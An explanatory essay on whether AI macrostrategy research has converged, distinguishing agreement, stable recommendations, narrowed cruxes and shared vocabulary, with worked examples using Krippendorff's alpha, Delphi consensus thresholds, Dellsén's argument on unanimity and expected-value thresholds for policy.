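# What counts as convergence in AI macrostrategy

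## AI macrostrategy and the question of whether it has converged

AI macrostrategy is research on which large-scale choices about advanced AI would improve or worsen the long-run outcome. Typical questions include whether governments should slow AI development, whether one leading AI project is safer than several close rivals, and which dangers should get money and talent first. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay from early 2023, defines it more practically as the study of how to prioritise resources now so that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work) turns out well.

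The field grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed. It still has no agreed name. In *Macrostrategy research*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated work of this kind on AI. It gives Forethought, a small research group, as the clearest example of an organisation with this focus. Other people do this work alongside forecasting at the AI Futures Project, technical safety research at Redwood Research, or grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy).

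Their outputs are mostly essays, reports and scenarios. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The team offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Other pieces argue that people are neglecting some problem, or estimate a single quantity, such as when AGI will arrive or how hard it will be to align (to make it pursue the aims its designers intend). The 2023 essay calls such estimates "parameter estimates" and distinguishes them from "holistic" models, which combine many estimates into advice. Its author guessed that hundreds of people worked on alignment but fewer than 20 worked mainly on holistic models.

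Researchers in this field can seldom check their conclusions against events because, as 80,000 Hours concedes, they theorise about AI systems and political conditions that do not exist yet. Funders and newcomers therefore have to rely on indirect signs that researchers are learning something, and convergence is the obvious one to look for.

Reports on whether the field has converged conflict. The 2023 essay described the strategic picture as much clearer than it had been a couple of years before. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, reported greater agreement about the worst risks. Late that year, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* described a community dividing into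 two camps over whether to race to superintelligence at all. All four could be right, because they concern different people, questions and kinds of convergence.

### Four basic terms

A *crucial consideration* is a fact or argument that, if accepted, would overturn a recommendation rather than merely adjust it. In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom compared it to a hiker's discovery, after fine-tuning a route, that the magnet in the compass has come loose and all the earlier reasoning about direction is worthless. Bostrom's AI examples include computer hardware. His best guess was that slower hardware progress would be better, because faster chips would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. By the same reasoning, a secretary who sets up a useful mailing list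 for Oxford's computer science department may make the world slightly worse in expectation.

Such considerations can arrive one after another and point in opposite directions, a pattern Bostrom called a "deliberation ladder". His main technological example was nanotechnology. The first argument is that we should fund it for its benefits in medicine and energy. The second is that we should not, because it could yield new weapons of mass destruction. The third is that we should after all, because otherwise irresponsible people will develop it first. The fourth is that responsible people already lead, so extra money would only leave less time to prepare. Bostrom added several more rungs and saw no reason to think he had reached the top. Everyone in a field can therefore agree on the advice at one rung even though one more argument could reverse it.

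*Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether an action does good or harm on balance. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, gave it a central place in his 2020 account of that work. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, wrote Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, or might increase it by handing an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's original posting of the article puts numbers on the cost of such doubt. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

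0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit per $25,000. Now suppose that a third of the "nothing" cases are really harms of 100 units:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit per $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet half its value has gone, which may put it below the return a funder requires. Muehlhauser had met this problem more often in AI governance than in grants for technical alignment research.

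Regulation of that general kind is also an *intermediate goal*, an aim more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single intervention such as a clause in a bill. The wording comes from Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which gives developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines as an example from global health.

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. One came up in the online discussion of *AI 2040*. A reader objected that limits on giant computing clusters might fail because researchers could publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. That reader wanted legal penalties for spreading new research ideas. Another reader thought a small laboratory was unlikely to reach superintelligence without massive computing power, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic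 progress depends on scale, but called the matter an important crux. The plan includes steps to slow algorithmic research. How much weight it should give them, relative to hardware controls, depends heavily on what a small laboratory could do.

### Consensus and clarity

In 2021 Muehlhauser published a second, more candid account, for readers who already shared his concern with the very long-run future. By then he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other veterans of the field. He reported "very little consensus" on which of them were even net-positive, that is, better achieved than not. The disagreement reached down to basic questions:

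- Is the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI lower if AI progress is faster, or if it is slower?
- Could developers robustly align a broadly superhuman system with human values if they built it by "prosaic" means, meaning roughly the machine-learning methods already in use?
- By which paths is AI most likely to lead to an existential catastrophe, or to an extremely good outcome?

Muehlhauser suspected that there was even less consensus on such questions than a few years earlier. He also thought strategic agreement was harder to reach here than in work on pandemics, another of Open Philanthropy's concerns. His evidence came from private conversations, and he gave no count of who held which view, so outsiders cannot check it. But he had unusual access and a strong reason to want more consensus, because the lack of clear goals was one of three bottlenecks that kept him from giving money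 away as fast as Open Philanthropy wished.

One reader of the 2021 account doubted that the problem was so hard, and suggested that everyone could support the goal of preparing key decision-makers to choose well when the time came. Muehlhauser answered that even goals of this type lacked consensus, though some objectors thought them unimportant rather than harmful. He added that there was a fair amount of unpublished work on intermediate goals, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions.

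A footnote to the 2021 account distinguishes strategic consensus, which is agreement among experts, from strategic clarity, which is knowing enough about which goals are worth pursuing to act on them. Open Philanthropy needed clarity, but not consensus, before spending large sums on a goal. Muehlhauser expected the two to usually go together, and he attributed the lack of consensus in AI governance to a lack of clarity on questions that evidence could not easily settle.

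They can come apart, and an earlier episode shows how. In 2017 the project manager of the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme wrote, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, that the community had a wide consensus against proposing concrete policy too early, apart from a few robust recommendations. The reason was that nobody knew the right direction. Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser? Should there be a national AI laboratory, or strict liability for AI accidents? People agreed on waiting because they lacked clarity about everything else. (The author no longer endorses the post.)

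Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, later broke strategic clarity into three components. The first is a detailed account of the problem, such as when transformative AI might arrive, who might build it and how it might fail. The second is knowledge of the available options, from export controls to company policies. The third is a "theory of victory", an account of what success would look like that lets people rank those options. *Advanced AI governance*, Maas's later literature review, sorts the field's research in a similar way, into problem-clarifying, option-identifying and prescriptive work.

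Maas also questioned whether the field needs consensus at all. Several groups, each with its own clear strategy, might together work better than one shared plan, provided that no group's work wrecks another's. Maas calls this minimal condition strategic coherence. If Maas is right, lasting disagreement doesn't prove that the field has failed, and a funder who waits for consensus may be waiting for something the field doesn't need.

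### Four meanings of "converged"

People who say that AI macrostrategy has converged may mean that researchers agree more than they used to, that recommendations have become stable, that disagreements have narrowed to fewer and better cruxes, or that everyone now uses the same words and categories. A hypothetical case shows how one of these can happen without the others.

Each January from 2023 to 2026, someone asks the same 20 researchers what governments should do first about the largest AI training runs. In 2023 the most popular answer is licensing, with 8 votes. In 2024 it is legal liability for developers, with 11. In 2025 it is a state-run laboratory, with 14, and in 2026 it is licensing again, with 17. Over the same years the researchers drop five competing names for the AI systems these runs produce and settle on "frontier models".

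Agreement among these researchers has grown, with votes for the leading answer rising from 8 in 20 to 17. Their vocabulary has also converged, although adopting a common name changed nobody's forecast or advice. Their recommendations have not become stable. A minister who followed the majority each year would have changed policy three times. The researchers have not narrowed their cruxes either. The 17 supporters of licensing have unrelated reasons for it, the three dissenters rest their case on a question that the majority considers irrelevant, and no discovery would change the minds of both sides. Observers could therefore report either rapid convergence or turnover without a gain in knowledge, depending on whether they count votes or track the advice.

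Other mixtures are just as possible. Two camps might stay split ten to ten on licensing for years but come to accept that the answer depends on what a small laboratory could build. They would have narrowed the crux without agreeing any more on licensing. People with opposed forecasts might also give the same advice year after year, for different reasons.

### What a claim of convergence has to specify

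A claim that the field has or has not converged can be checked only if it is clear whose views it covers, on which question, over what period, by what measure and at what level of detail.

The choice of people matters because a group's membership changes. Muehlhauser suggested that consensus might have fallen partly because the field had more veterans than before, and hence more views. Agreement can drop in this way without anyone changing their mind. The choice of question matters because people who agree that a goal would do good may still disagree on whether it is worth the effort, as they did in the exchange about preparing decision-makers. A period is needed because convergence is a change over time, whereas the degree of agreement is how similar a group's answers are at one time. The measure may be a survey, a set of interviews or one person's impression, and these are not equally strong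 evidence. Grain is how specific the claim is. Nearly everyone may accept that audits of AI companies are good while few agree on who should audit what, and with which powers.

The reports that seemed to conflict look different once these details are filled in:

| Source | Whose views | Question | Period | Measure | Grain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser (2021) | Veterans of AI governance concerned with the long-run future | Which goals are net-positive | "A few years ago" to 2021 | Impression from private discussions | Intermediate goals |
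| *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* | The author's own | How clear the strategic picture is | A couple of years, to early 2023 | Personal judgement | Forecasts, such as when AGI arrives and who builds it |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | 17 AI safety experts | How AI could go wrong and what to do about it | None: one round | Semi-structured interviews | Broad outlook |
| Berger and Oehlsen | Mainly AI company leaders and prominent researchers | Whether advanced AI poses catastrophic risks | 2015 to 2025 | Public statements and changes of research focus | Whole categories of risk |

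The interviews took place only once, so they cannot show whether agreement grew or shrank. The 2023 essay is about one person's clarity, and in the discussion below it, its author withdrew an estimate that AI takeoff would take a year or two, replacing it with a median of about three and a half years. Berger and Oehlsen do not contradict Muehlhauser. They describe growing agreement about dangers, but they still found substantial disagreement among experts about how different policies would affect those dangers, which is much closer to the question Muehlhauser had asked.

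## Agreement among researchers

*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, compares philosophy with the hard sciences using a definition of convergence that also applies easily to AI strategy. Chalmers defines a group's collective convergence on an answer as the increase in its degree of agreement on that answer from the start of a period to its end. If no answer is specified in advance, Chalmers uses whichever one is dominant at the end.

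In the earlier example of 20 researchers, the answer to track is licensing, which rose from 8 votes to 17. Convergence in this sense compares only the votes at two dates, so the two years in which other answers led do not affect the result.

A single survey cannot show convergence, because it measures agreement at only one time. In 2009 David Chalmers and David Bourget put 30 philosophical questions to the members of 99 leading departments, and about 47% of roughly 2,000 people replied. Only one view, that the external world is real and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the leading view had less than 60%. Chalmers notes that finding out whether philosophers had converged would require similar surveys from 1909, 1809 and so on.

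Low agreement on a field's big questions is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks, since people consider a question big partly because they disagree about it. Once nearly everyone accepts an answer, people tend to stop counting the question as big. Chalmers would correct for this by asking each generation about the big questions from earlier surveys as well as its own. In AI strategy, somebody could start by asking researchers Muehlhauser's three basic questions from 2021 every few years.

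Surveys can show that researchers increasingly agree, but not that they are getting closer to the truth. Philosophers appear to have moved towards atheism and, to a lesser extent, towards physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical. Someone who believes in God or in a non-physical mind will see that shift as a step backwards. Likewise, if AI researchers came to agree that having a single leading AI project is safer than having several rival ones, a critic who fears concentrated power above all would accept that they agreed and conclude that the field had got worse.

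Chalmers argues that agreement matters because we value collective knowledge. One person may know something that most of their peers deny, but a seriously divided community cannot collectively know the answer, and neither can the wider public that relies on it. If AI strategists are evenly split on a question, some of them may still know the answer, but a funder has no settled view to adopt and has to judge the arguments or choose whom to trust.

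### Counting agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of researchers who give the same answer. Ten researchers form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. If they split 5–5 on a yes-or-no question, each side contains 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs, so 20 of the 45 pairs agree, or 44%. If three researchers then switch sides, making the split 8–2, the majority contains 28 pairs and the minority contains one, so 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 64%.

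Whether agreement has grown depends on which researchers one counts. Suppose there are two camps of ten. At first, camp A favours a proposal by 6–4 and camp B opposes it by 6–4. Later, everyone in camp A favours it and everyone in camp B opposes it. Within each camp, the number of pairs who agree has risen from 21 of 45 to all 45. But the vote across all 20 people is still 10–10, so overall agreement has not changed. Chalmers remarks that subcommunities can converge in this way while the community as a whole does not. If AI safety researchers are dividing into two camps over racing to superintelligence, as some observers think, members of each camp may sincerely report a growing consensus.

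Counting pairs has another weakness: some pairs would agree by chance. Chalmers suggests a statistic that allows for this, Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs of researchers who give different answers, across all the questions. Expected disagreement is the share who would differ if the same answers were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees on everything, and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Here are ten imaginary researchers answering four questions in two different years.

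| Question | 2023 (yes–no) | Pairs who differ | 2026 (yes–no) | Pairs who differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should governments license the largest training runs? | 5–5 | 25 | 8–2 | 16 |
| Should one state-run laboratory train all the most advanced AI? | 4–6 | 24 | 1–9 | 9 |
| Should companies let anyone download their best models? | 5–5 | 25 | 2–8 | 16 |
| Should companies have to report serious accidents? | 6–4 | 24 | 9–1 | 9 |
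| Total | 20–20 | 98 of 180 | 20–20 | 50 of 180 |

In 2023 the observed disagreement is 98 ÷ 180 = 0.544. For the expected disagreement, put all 40 answers into one pool and ignore which question each belongs to. The pool contains 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs of answers, of which 20 × 20 = 400 consist of a yes and a no, so the expected disagreement is 400 ÷ 780 = 0.513. Alpha is then

1 − 0.544 ÷ 0.513 = −0.06.

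About 46% of pairs agreed in 2023, but that is slightly less than chance would produce. In 2026 the pool again contains 20 of each answer, while observed disagreement has fallen to 50 ÷ 180 = 0.278. Alpha rises to

1 − 0.278 ÷ 0.513 = 0.46.

By this measure the researchers have converged, though they remain well short of full agreement.

Alpha can fall below zero even when most researchers support every proposal. Suppose ten researchers vote on four proposals and each proposal wins 9–1. Observed disagreement is 36 ÷ 180 = 0.2. The pooled answers contain 36 yeses and 4 noes, so expected disagreement is 144 ÷ 780 = 0.185 and alpha is −0.08. This is because the same pattern would appear if each researcher said yes nine times in ten, whatever the proposal. The support may be real, but the answers don't show that researchers agree on which proposals are better than others, and a government with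 time for only one of the four would need to know that. Surveys of AI policy that list mostly popular ideas are open to this problem.

Alpha also works for groups of different sizes and for panels where some people skip questions. It can weight disagreements by distance, so that forecasts of AGI in 2030 and 2032 count as closer than forecasts of 2030 and 2060.

Chalmers wants a measure of convergence on which a rise in support for an answer from 79% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 40% to 60%, though both are gains of 20 percentage points. The share of pairs of researchers who agree is one such measure. In a large group split 40–60 on a yes-or-no question, about 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of pairs agree. After a swing to 60–40 the share is still 52%, because the majority has only changed sides. The rise from 79% to 99% increases the share from 67% to 98%. Chalmers would give slightly more weight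 to steps near unanimity, for instance by setting negative alphas to zero and squaring the rest. This keeps something of the mathematical sense of convergence, in which a series gets arbitrarily close to its limit. However, the swing from 40% to 60% may matter more to a politician who counts how many researchers support each answer, because the majority's advice has reversed.

### What people call a consensus

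Few people who announce a consensus report a statistic like alpha. Delphi studies show how much the use of the word "consensus" varies. In a Delphi study, the organisers ask a panel of experts to answer a questionnaire anonymously, then tell them how the group answered and let them revise their judgements, usually over two or three rounds. Medical researchers often use the method where trials are impractical or evidence is thin, so it is tempting for AI strategy too.

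In *Defining consensus*, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of experts in agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. In 86 of the studies, the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those 86 had fixed a threshold beforehand, which matters because a researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the answers can find consensus in almost any set of votes.

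A decade later, Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies, including only those that stated a criterion for consensus. Of these, 81% used percentage agreement. The median threshold was again 75%, but thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%, and 61% of the studies did not report when the researchers had chosen their definition. The answer scale can also affect how much consensus a study finds. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison in which, with the same 75% threshold, a five-point scale produced the least consensus and a nine-point scale, on which more points counted as agreement, produced the most.

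*A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* sets a low threshold, counting agreement of 51 to 60% as "weak consensus". At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, consensus is not a percentage but means that no one openly objects, as the philosopher John Beatty notes in *Consensus*, a 2018 conference abstract. Outsiders learn little from this about how far the members agree. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, point out that up to 40% of a panel may reject the "consensus" it publishes, and that readers seldom learn who these people are or what they think. If AI strategists announce a consensus on, say, licensing, a reader would first want to know the threshold, and then whether they chose it before they saw the votes.

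Consensus also differs from stability, which means that answers have stopped changing between rounds. Take a panel of 20 with a threshold of 75%:

- The panel splits 10–10 in two successive rounds and nobody moves. Its answers are stable, but there is no consensus.
- Support grows from 9 to 12 to 15, and the organisers stop because the panel has reached the threshold. They have a consensus, but three people were still changing sides in each round, and no one knows what a fourth round would bring.
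- Support is 15 in both rounds, but five supporters and five opponents have changed places. The total is stable while half the panel has changed its mind.

Delphi researchers rarely check whether agreement lasts. In Schifano and Niederberger's sample, 9% of studies ended because judgements had become stable, 30% ended after a fixed number of rounds, and 46% gave no clear reason for stopping. Some organisers drop a question once it has passed the threshold, so nobody can find out whether the agreement would have lasted. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* used a stricter rule, requiring 75% support in two consecutive ratings. In AI strategy, where one new argument may overturn a recommendation, the interval between ratings would have to be longer than the few weeks or months between Delphi rounds. Two votes a year apart, with a major model release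 in between, would be a better test.

Delphi panels raise a further difficulty because the experts see how the group voted before they vote again. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion if they learned that over 75% already shared it. They may have had good reason to defer, but their later votes then partly repeat the earlier ones, so counting the experts who agree overstates how many have weighed the question for themselves.

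### When agreement is evidence of truth

Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that we have reason to believe what a group of experts agree on if the best explanation of their agreement is that they know it. That explanation has to be more likely than the alternatives, which are that the experts were lucky, that a shared bias or misleading evidence led them all into error, or that they put up a united front for some other purpose. Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree, that together make these alternatives less likely.

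*Social calibration* requires people to mean the same things by their terms and to apply the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of failure is the document that the United Nations population conference in Cairo adopted in 1994. It left terms such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights" open to several readings, which let groups with different views act as if they agreed. People don't need to agree on everything. Physicists use the same equations of quantum mechanics while disputing what they imply about reality, so their consensus covers only the equations. In AI strategy, one supporter of a "pause" may mean a six-month halt to the largest training runs, while another means an indefinite international ban. Their consensus covers only what both proposals contain.

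*Apparent consilience of evidence* requires several different kinds of evidence that seem to support the same conclusion. For example, researchers who believe that competition between AI companies makes accidents more likely would better meet this criterion if they could cite past industrial races, formal models of competition and the companies' own conduct than if they all based their belief on the same essay.

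*Social diversity* requires that the people who agree have different interests and backgrounds. In a later survey of the debate, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller imagines scientists who agree, based on population studies and laboratory work, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Their evidence is varied, but the conclusion may still be false if tobacco companies paid for all of it. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objects that better methods of assessing evidence can serve the purpose Miller assigns to diversity, and that too much diversity may even be a hindrance. Stegenga's remedy is harder to apply in AI strategy, where methods are new. The field is also so small that a few shared funders, employers or influential books could explain a good deal of the agreement within it.

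The philosopher Aviezer Tucker more or less thinks that a large and varied enough group would be safe from error. He argues that if people who are not coerced and share no interest or bias all reach the same view, the most likely explanation is knowledge. Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, replies that agreement in the history of science has often come from unrelated influences that happened to push in the same direction. Miller sides with Solomon on this point, because people are subject to so many influences on so many topics that, on some topics, those influences are bound to push them the same way.

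The dispute matters for the 17 imaginary supporters of licensing, who voted for unrelated reasons. Their agreement means more if those reasons are separate pieces of evidence, such as the record of nuclear regulation and accident reports from AI companies. It means less if one supporter hopes for a job at the licensing agency and another follows a party line. The vote is 17–3 in both cases, so anyone who wants to learn from it has to ask for the reasons.

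In a 2025 editorial, Holden Thorp, the editor of the journal *Science*, proposed replacing "scientific consensus" with "convergence of evidence". According to *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, an essay in reply, Thorp worries that the public takes "consensus" to mean something like the result of an opinion poll, which opponents can discredit by finding a few scientists who disagree. In a passage reproduced in Science Surf's *How to consensus*, Thorp wrote that scientists use the word to describe independent strands of research coming to support the same result. 4gravitons' *There Is No Shortcut to Saying What You Mean* (2025) explains that Thorp's phrase is meant to make clear that a finding rests on more than social pressure and would survive even if someone silenced the scientists who promote it. The phrase was already popular in the 1950s, before "scientific consensus" overtook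 it in the 1980s and 1990s.

According to the essay in reply, the new words would probably not help much. Researchers in one field tend to have the same teachers, funders and reviewers, and to choose similar tests, so their lines of inquiry may be less independent than they look. The essay argues instead for "consilience", the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's term for a match between evidence of different kinds. Its example is Charles Darwin, who drew on evidence from animal breeding, geology and the distribution of species.

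That objection is especially strong in AI strategy. An expert survey, a scenario and a formal model may all predict that AI progress will speed up sharply once AI systems do most AI research. If all three take their estimate of the speed-up from the same forecast, they are one line of evidence. Thorp's wording would still be an improvement there, because listeners who are told that evidence has converged have reason to ask which evidence.

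### Why unanimity can be weaker evidence

Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a layperson should often find agreement among 95 of 100 experts more persuasive than agreement among all 100. Under Dellsén's strict definition, groupthink occurs when a majority forms and virtually all the remaining experts then adopt its view without weighing the evidence. This tends to produce unanimity, whereas independent thinkers tend to leave a few dissenters because each makes occasional mistakes. Unanimity therefore makes it more likely that groupthink has occurred, and if it has, the experts who joined after the majority formed provide no further evidence for the view.

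Researchers have agreed on a false result before. Early in the twentieth century, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a nonexistent form of radiation that René Blondlot, a renowned colleague, claimed to have discovered.

In an example from Dellsén, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, and gives groupthink a probability of only 1%. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts judges independently, with a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Under these assumptions, the evidence for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it. Full agreement still supports the theory, but only about as much as agreement among 86.

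A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. If the theory is true and there is no groupthink, the chance that all 49 remaining experts accept it is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%. The chance that exactly 44 of them do, for a total of 95, is about 18.5%. If the theory is false and there is no groupthink, both chances are practically zero. Now assume, purely for illustration, that groupthink would produce a total of 100 half the time and a total of exactly 95 one time in a hundred, whether the theory is true or false. To see how strongly a result supports the theory, divide its probability if the theory is true by its probability if the theory is false. For 100 out of 100 this gives

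(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0057) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

For 95 out of 100 it gives

(0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.185) ÷ (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 1,800.

Unanimity roughly doubles the odds that the theory is true, while 95 votes out of 100 multiply them by about 1,800. The size of this gap depends heavily on the invented figures and on the generous assumption that experts outside groupthink are fully independent. The finding that 95 votes are stronger evidence than 100 depends less on them, because groupthink can give a false theory all 100 votes, and a true theory seldom gets all 100 without groupthink.

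Dellsén limits the claim to people who have little to go on apart from the distribution of expert opinion. It doesn't apply where experts could hardly be wrong, as with the shape of the Earth. It also doesn't mean that more dissent is always better. In the example, support for the theory falls again when fewer than 95 experts accept it.

The example also depends on experts who are right 90% of the time. AI strategists can seldom check their conclusions against events, so nobody knows how often they are right. If each had only an even chance of being right, their independent votes would carry no information, however many of them agreed. But Dellsén's warning about conformity still applies. In a small field where people read one another's drafts and apply to the same funders, a recommendation with no critics at all should make readers ask whether anyone has tried to criticise it.

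### Hidden disagreement

Experts sometimes deliberately hide their disagreements. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences issued *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a consensus statement by leading geneticists. The geneticists disagreed deeply about what levels of exposure were safe, but they concealed this in the report. Miller, drawing on historical work by Beatty, gives two reasons. The geneticists feared that if they looked divided, physicists would claim radiation safety as their own subject. They also believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. Readers of the report could not have distinguished this agreement from a real one.

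The episode shows how a demand for unanimity can affect the people who have to meet it. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that insisting on unanimity or near-unanimity damages their deliberation and tempts them to misreport their views. They argue that a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which improves when the group includes a minority that the others cannot dismiss.

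Beatty and Moore recommend what they call "deliberative acceptance", which they adapt from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. In Gilbert's account, a group accepts a claim when its members commit to letting it stand as the group's position, though individual members may still doubt it. A committee can thus take a single position on what to do and still report accurately how many of its members were persuaded.

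A group that claims to be unanimous is more exposed to attempts to make experts look divided than one that reports its disagreements, because a single defector is enough to refute the claim. If the group has already reported a vote of 17–3, it loses nothing when the three dissenters speak up. Published dissent may still be useful to people who want to stall, and companies have paid for studies that contradict mainstream climate science to make the experts look divided.

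People who write joint statements on AI policy face pressures much like those of 1956. They may fear that politicians will ignore a divided field or turn to industry economists instead. A list of signatures doesn't show who refused to sign or who signed with private doubts. If the 20 imaginary researchers published their advice on licensing with the vote and the three dissenters' reasons, a minister would learn which question the dissenters thought decisive and could ask the other 17 why they considered it irrelevant.

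## Recommendations that stay the same when beliefs differ

A minister deciding what to do about AI may not need researchers to agree about the facts. A confident driver and a nervous one disagree about the chance of a crash, but both wear seat belts, because wearing one takes so little effort that even the confident driver's estimate justifies it. Advice is a *stable recommendation* if it stays the same across people with different beliefs, or across time as new considerations arrive.

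### The threshold for acting

Suppose an AI catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk, so the probability falls from p to p(1 − r). The expected loss then falls by prL. The policy is worth its cost if prL > C, which means

p > C ÷ (rL).

The right-hand side is a threshold. Everyone whose estimate of p lies above it should support the policy, however far apart their estimates are.

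In one study, sceptical and worried forecasters gave median estimates of 0.12% and 20% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Suppose they agree that a policy would remove a tenth of the risk, so that r = 0.1:

| Cost as a share of the loss | Threshold for p | Sceptics (0.12%) | Worried (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 0.1% | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| 3% | 30% | Don't act | Don't act |

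Both groups support the policy if it costs less than 0.012% of the loss and reject it if it costs more than 2%. In between, only the worried forecasters support it. Even where the groups agree, they value the policy very differently. At a cost of 0.01%, the worried forecasters expect benefits worth 200 times the cost, while the sceptics expect 1.2 times. If that cost rose by a quarter, the sceptics would stop supporting the policy.

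Some policies are worth adopting even without a catastrophe. Better cybersecurity, for instance, also protects hospitals from ordinary criminals. If these everyday benefits are worth B, the threshold becomes (C − B) ÷ (rL). If B exceeds C, even someone who puts p at zero should want the policy.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look for policies of roughly this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute. They expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did. They would not use the formula, because they think nobody can put a well-founded number on p without a useful record of similar events or a precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A policy's downsides are also hard to state, since a licensing law, for example, restricts people's freedom because of beliefs they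 may reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their "no regret" policies include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

People can even support the same policies for opposite reasons. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but argues that this would be because AI is *not* normal. On this view, it is especially important not to slow the development of defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

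### When people disagree about the direction of the effect

So far everyone has expected the policy to reduce the risk. Suppose instead that two researchers both put p at 20%, but one thinks a licensing scheme would remove a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1) and the other thinks it would add a twentieth (r = −0.05). Before costs, the first expects a gain of 2% of L and the second a loss of 1%. If new evidence persuades both that p is 40%, the first expects a gain of 4% and the second a loss of 2%. They still agree on p, but the gap between their estimates of the policy's value has doubled from 3% to 6% of L.

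Narayanan and Kapoor take the second position on what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that, with limited exceptions, these measures make the risks worse in the long run. If many products rely on one model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them, and if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Persuading Narayanan and Kapoor that there is a greater danger of models falling into the wrong hands would therefore not win their support for licences.

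One person may also be unsure of the sign. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth. The expected value of r is

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.02.

If the policy costs 0.01% of the loss, the threshold for acting rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The worried forecasters would still act, but the sceptics no longer would. Doubt about whether the policy helps or harms can therefore end an agreement, even when both groups share that doubt equally.

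It also limits Winter and Bullock's argument in *Radical Optionality* that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive in the near or medium term, almost anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth its cost. This follows from the formula, because a huge L makes the threshold tiny for any positive r. But a huge L also magnifies the harm from a policy that worsens the odds. The steps they want governments to take immediately include reporting requirements and whistleblower protection, which few people in this debate expect to increase the danger.

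### Common ground between two opposed views

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, examines how much advice can stay the same despite a deep disagreement about AI. Three of its six authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Narayanan and Kapoor represented the opposing view. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the others together.

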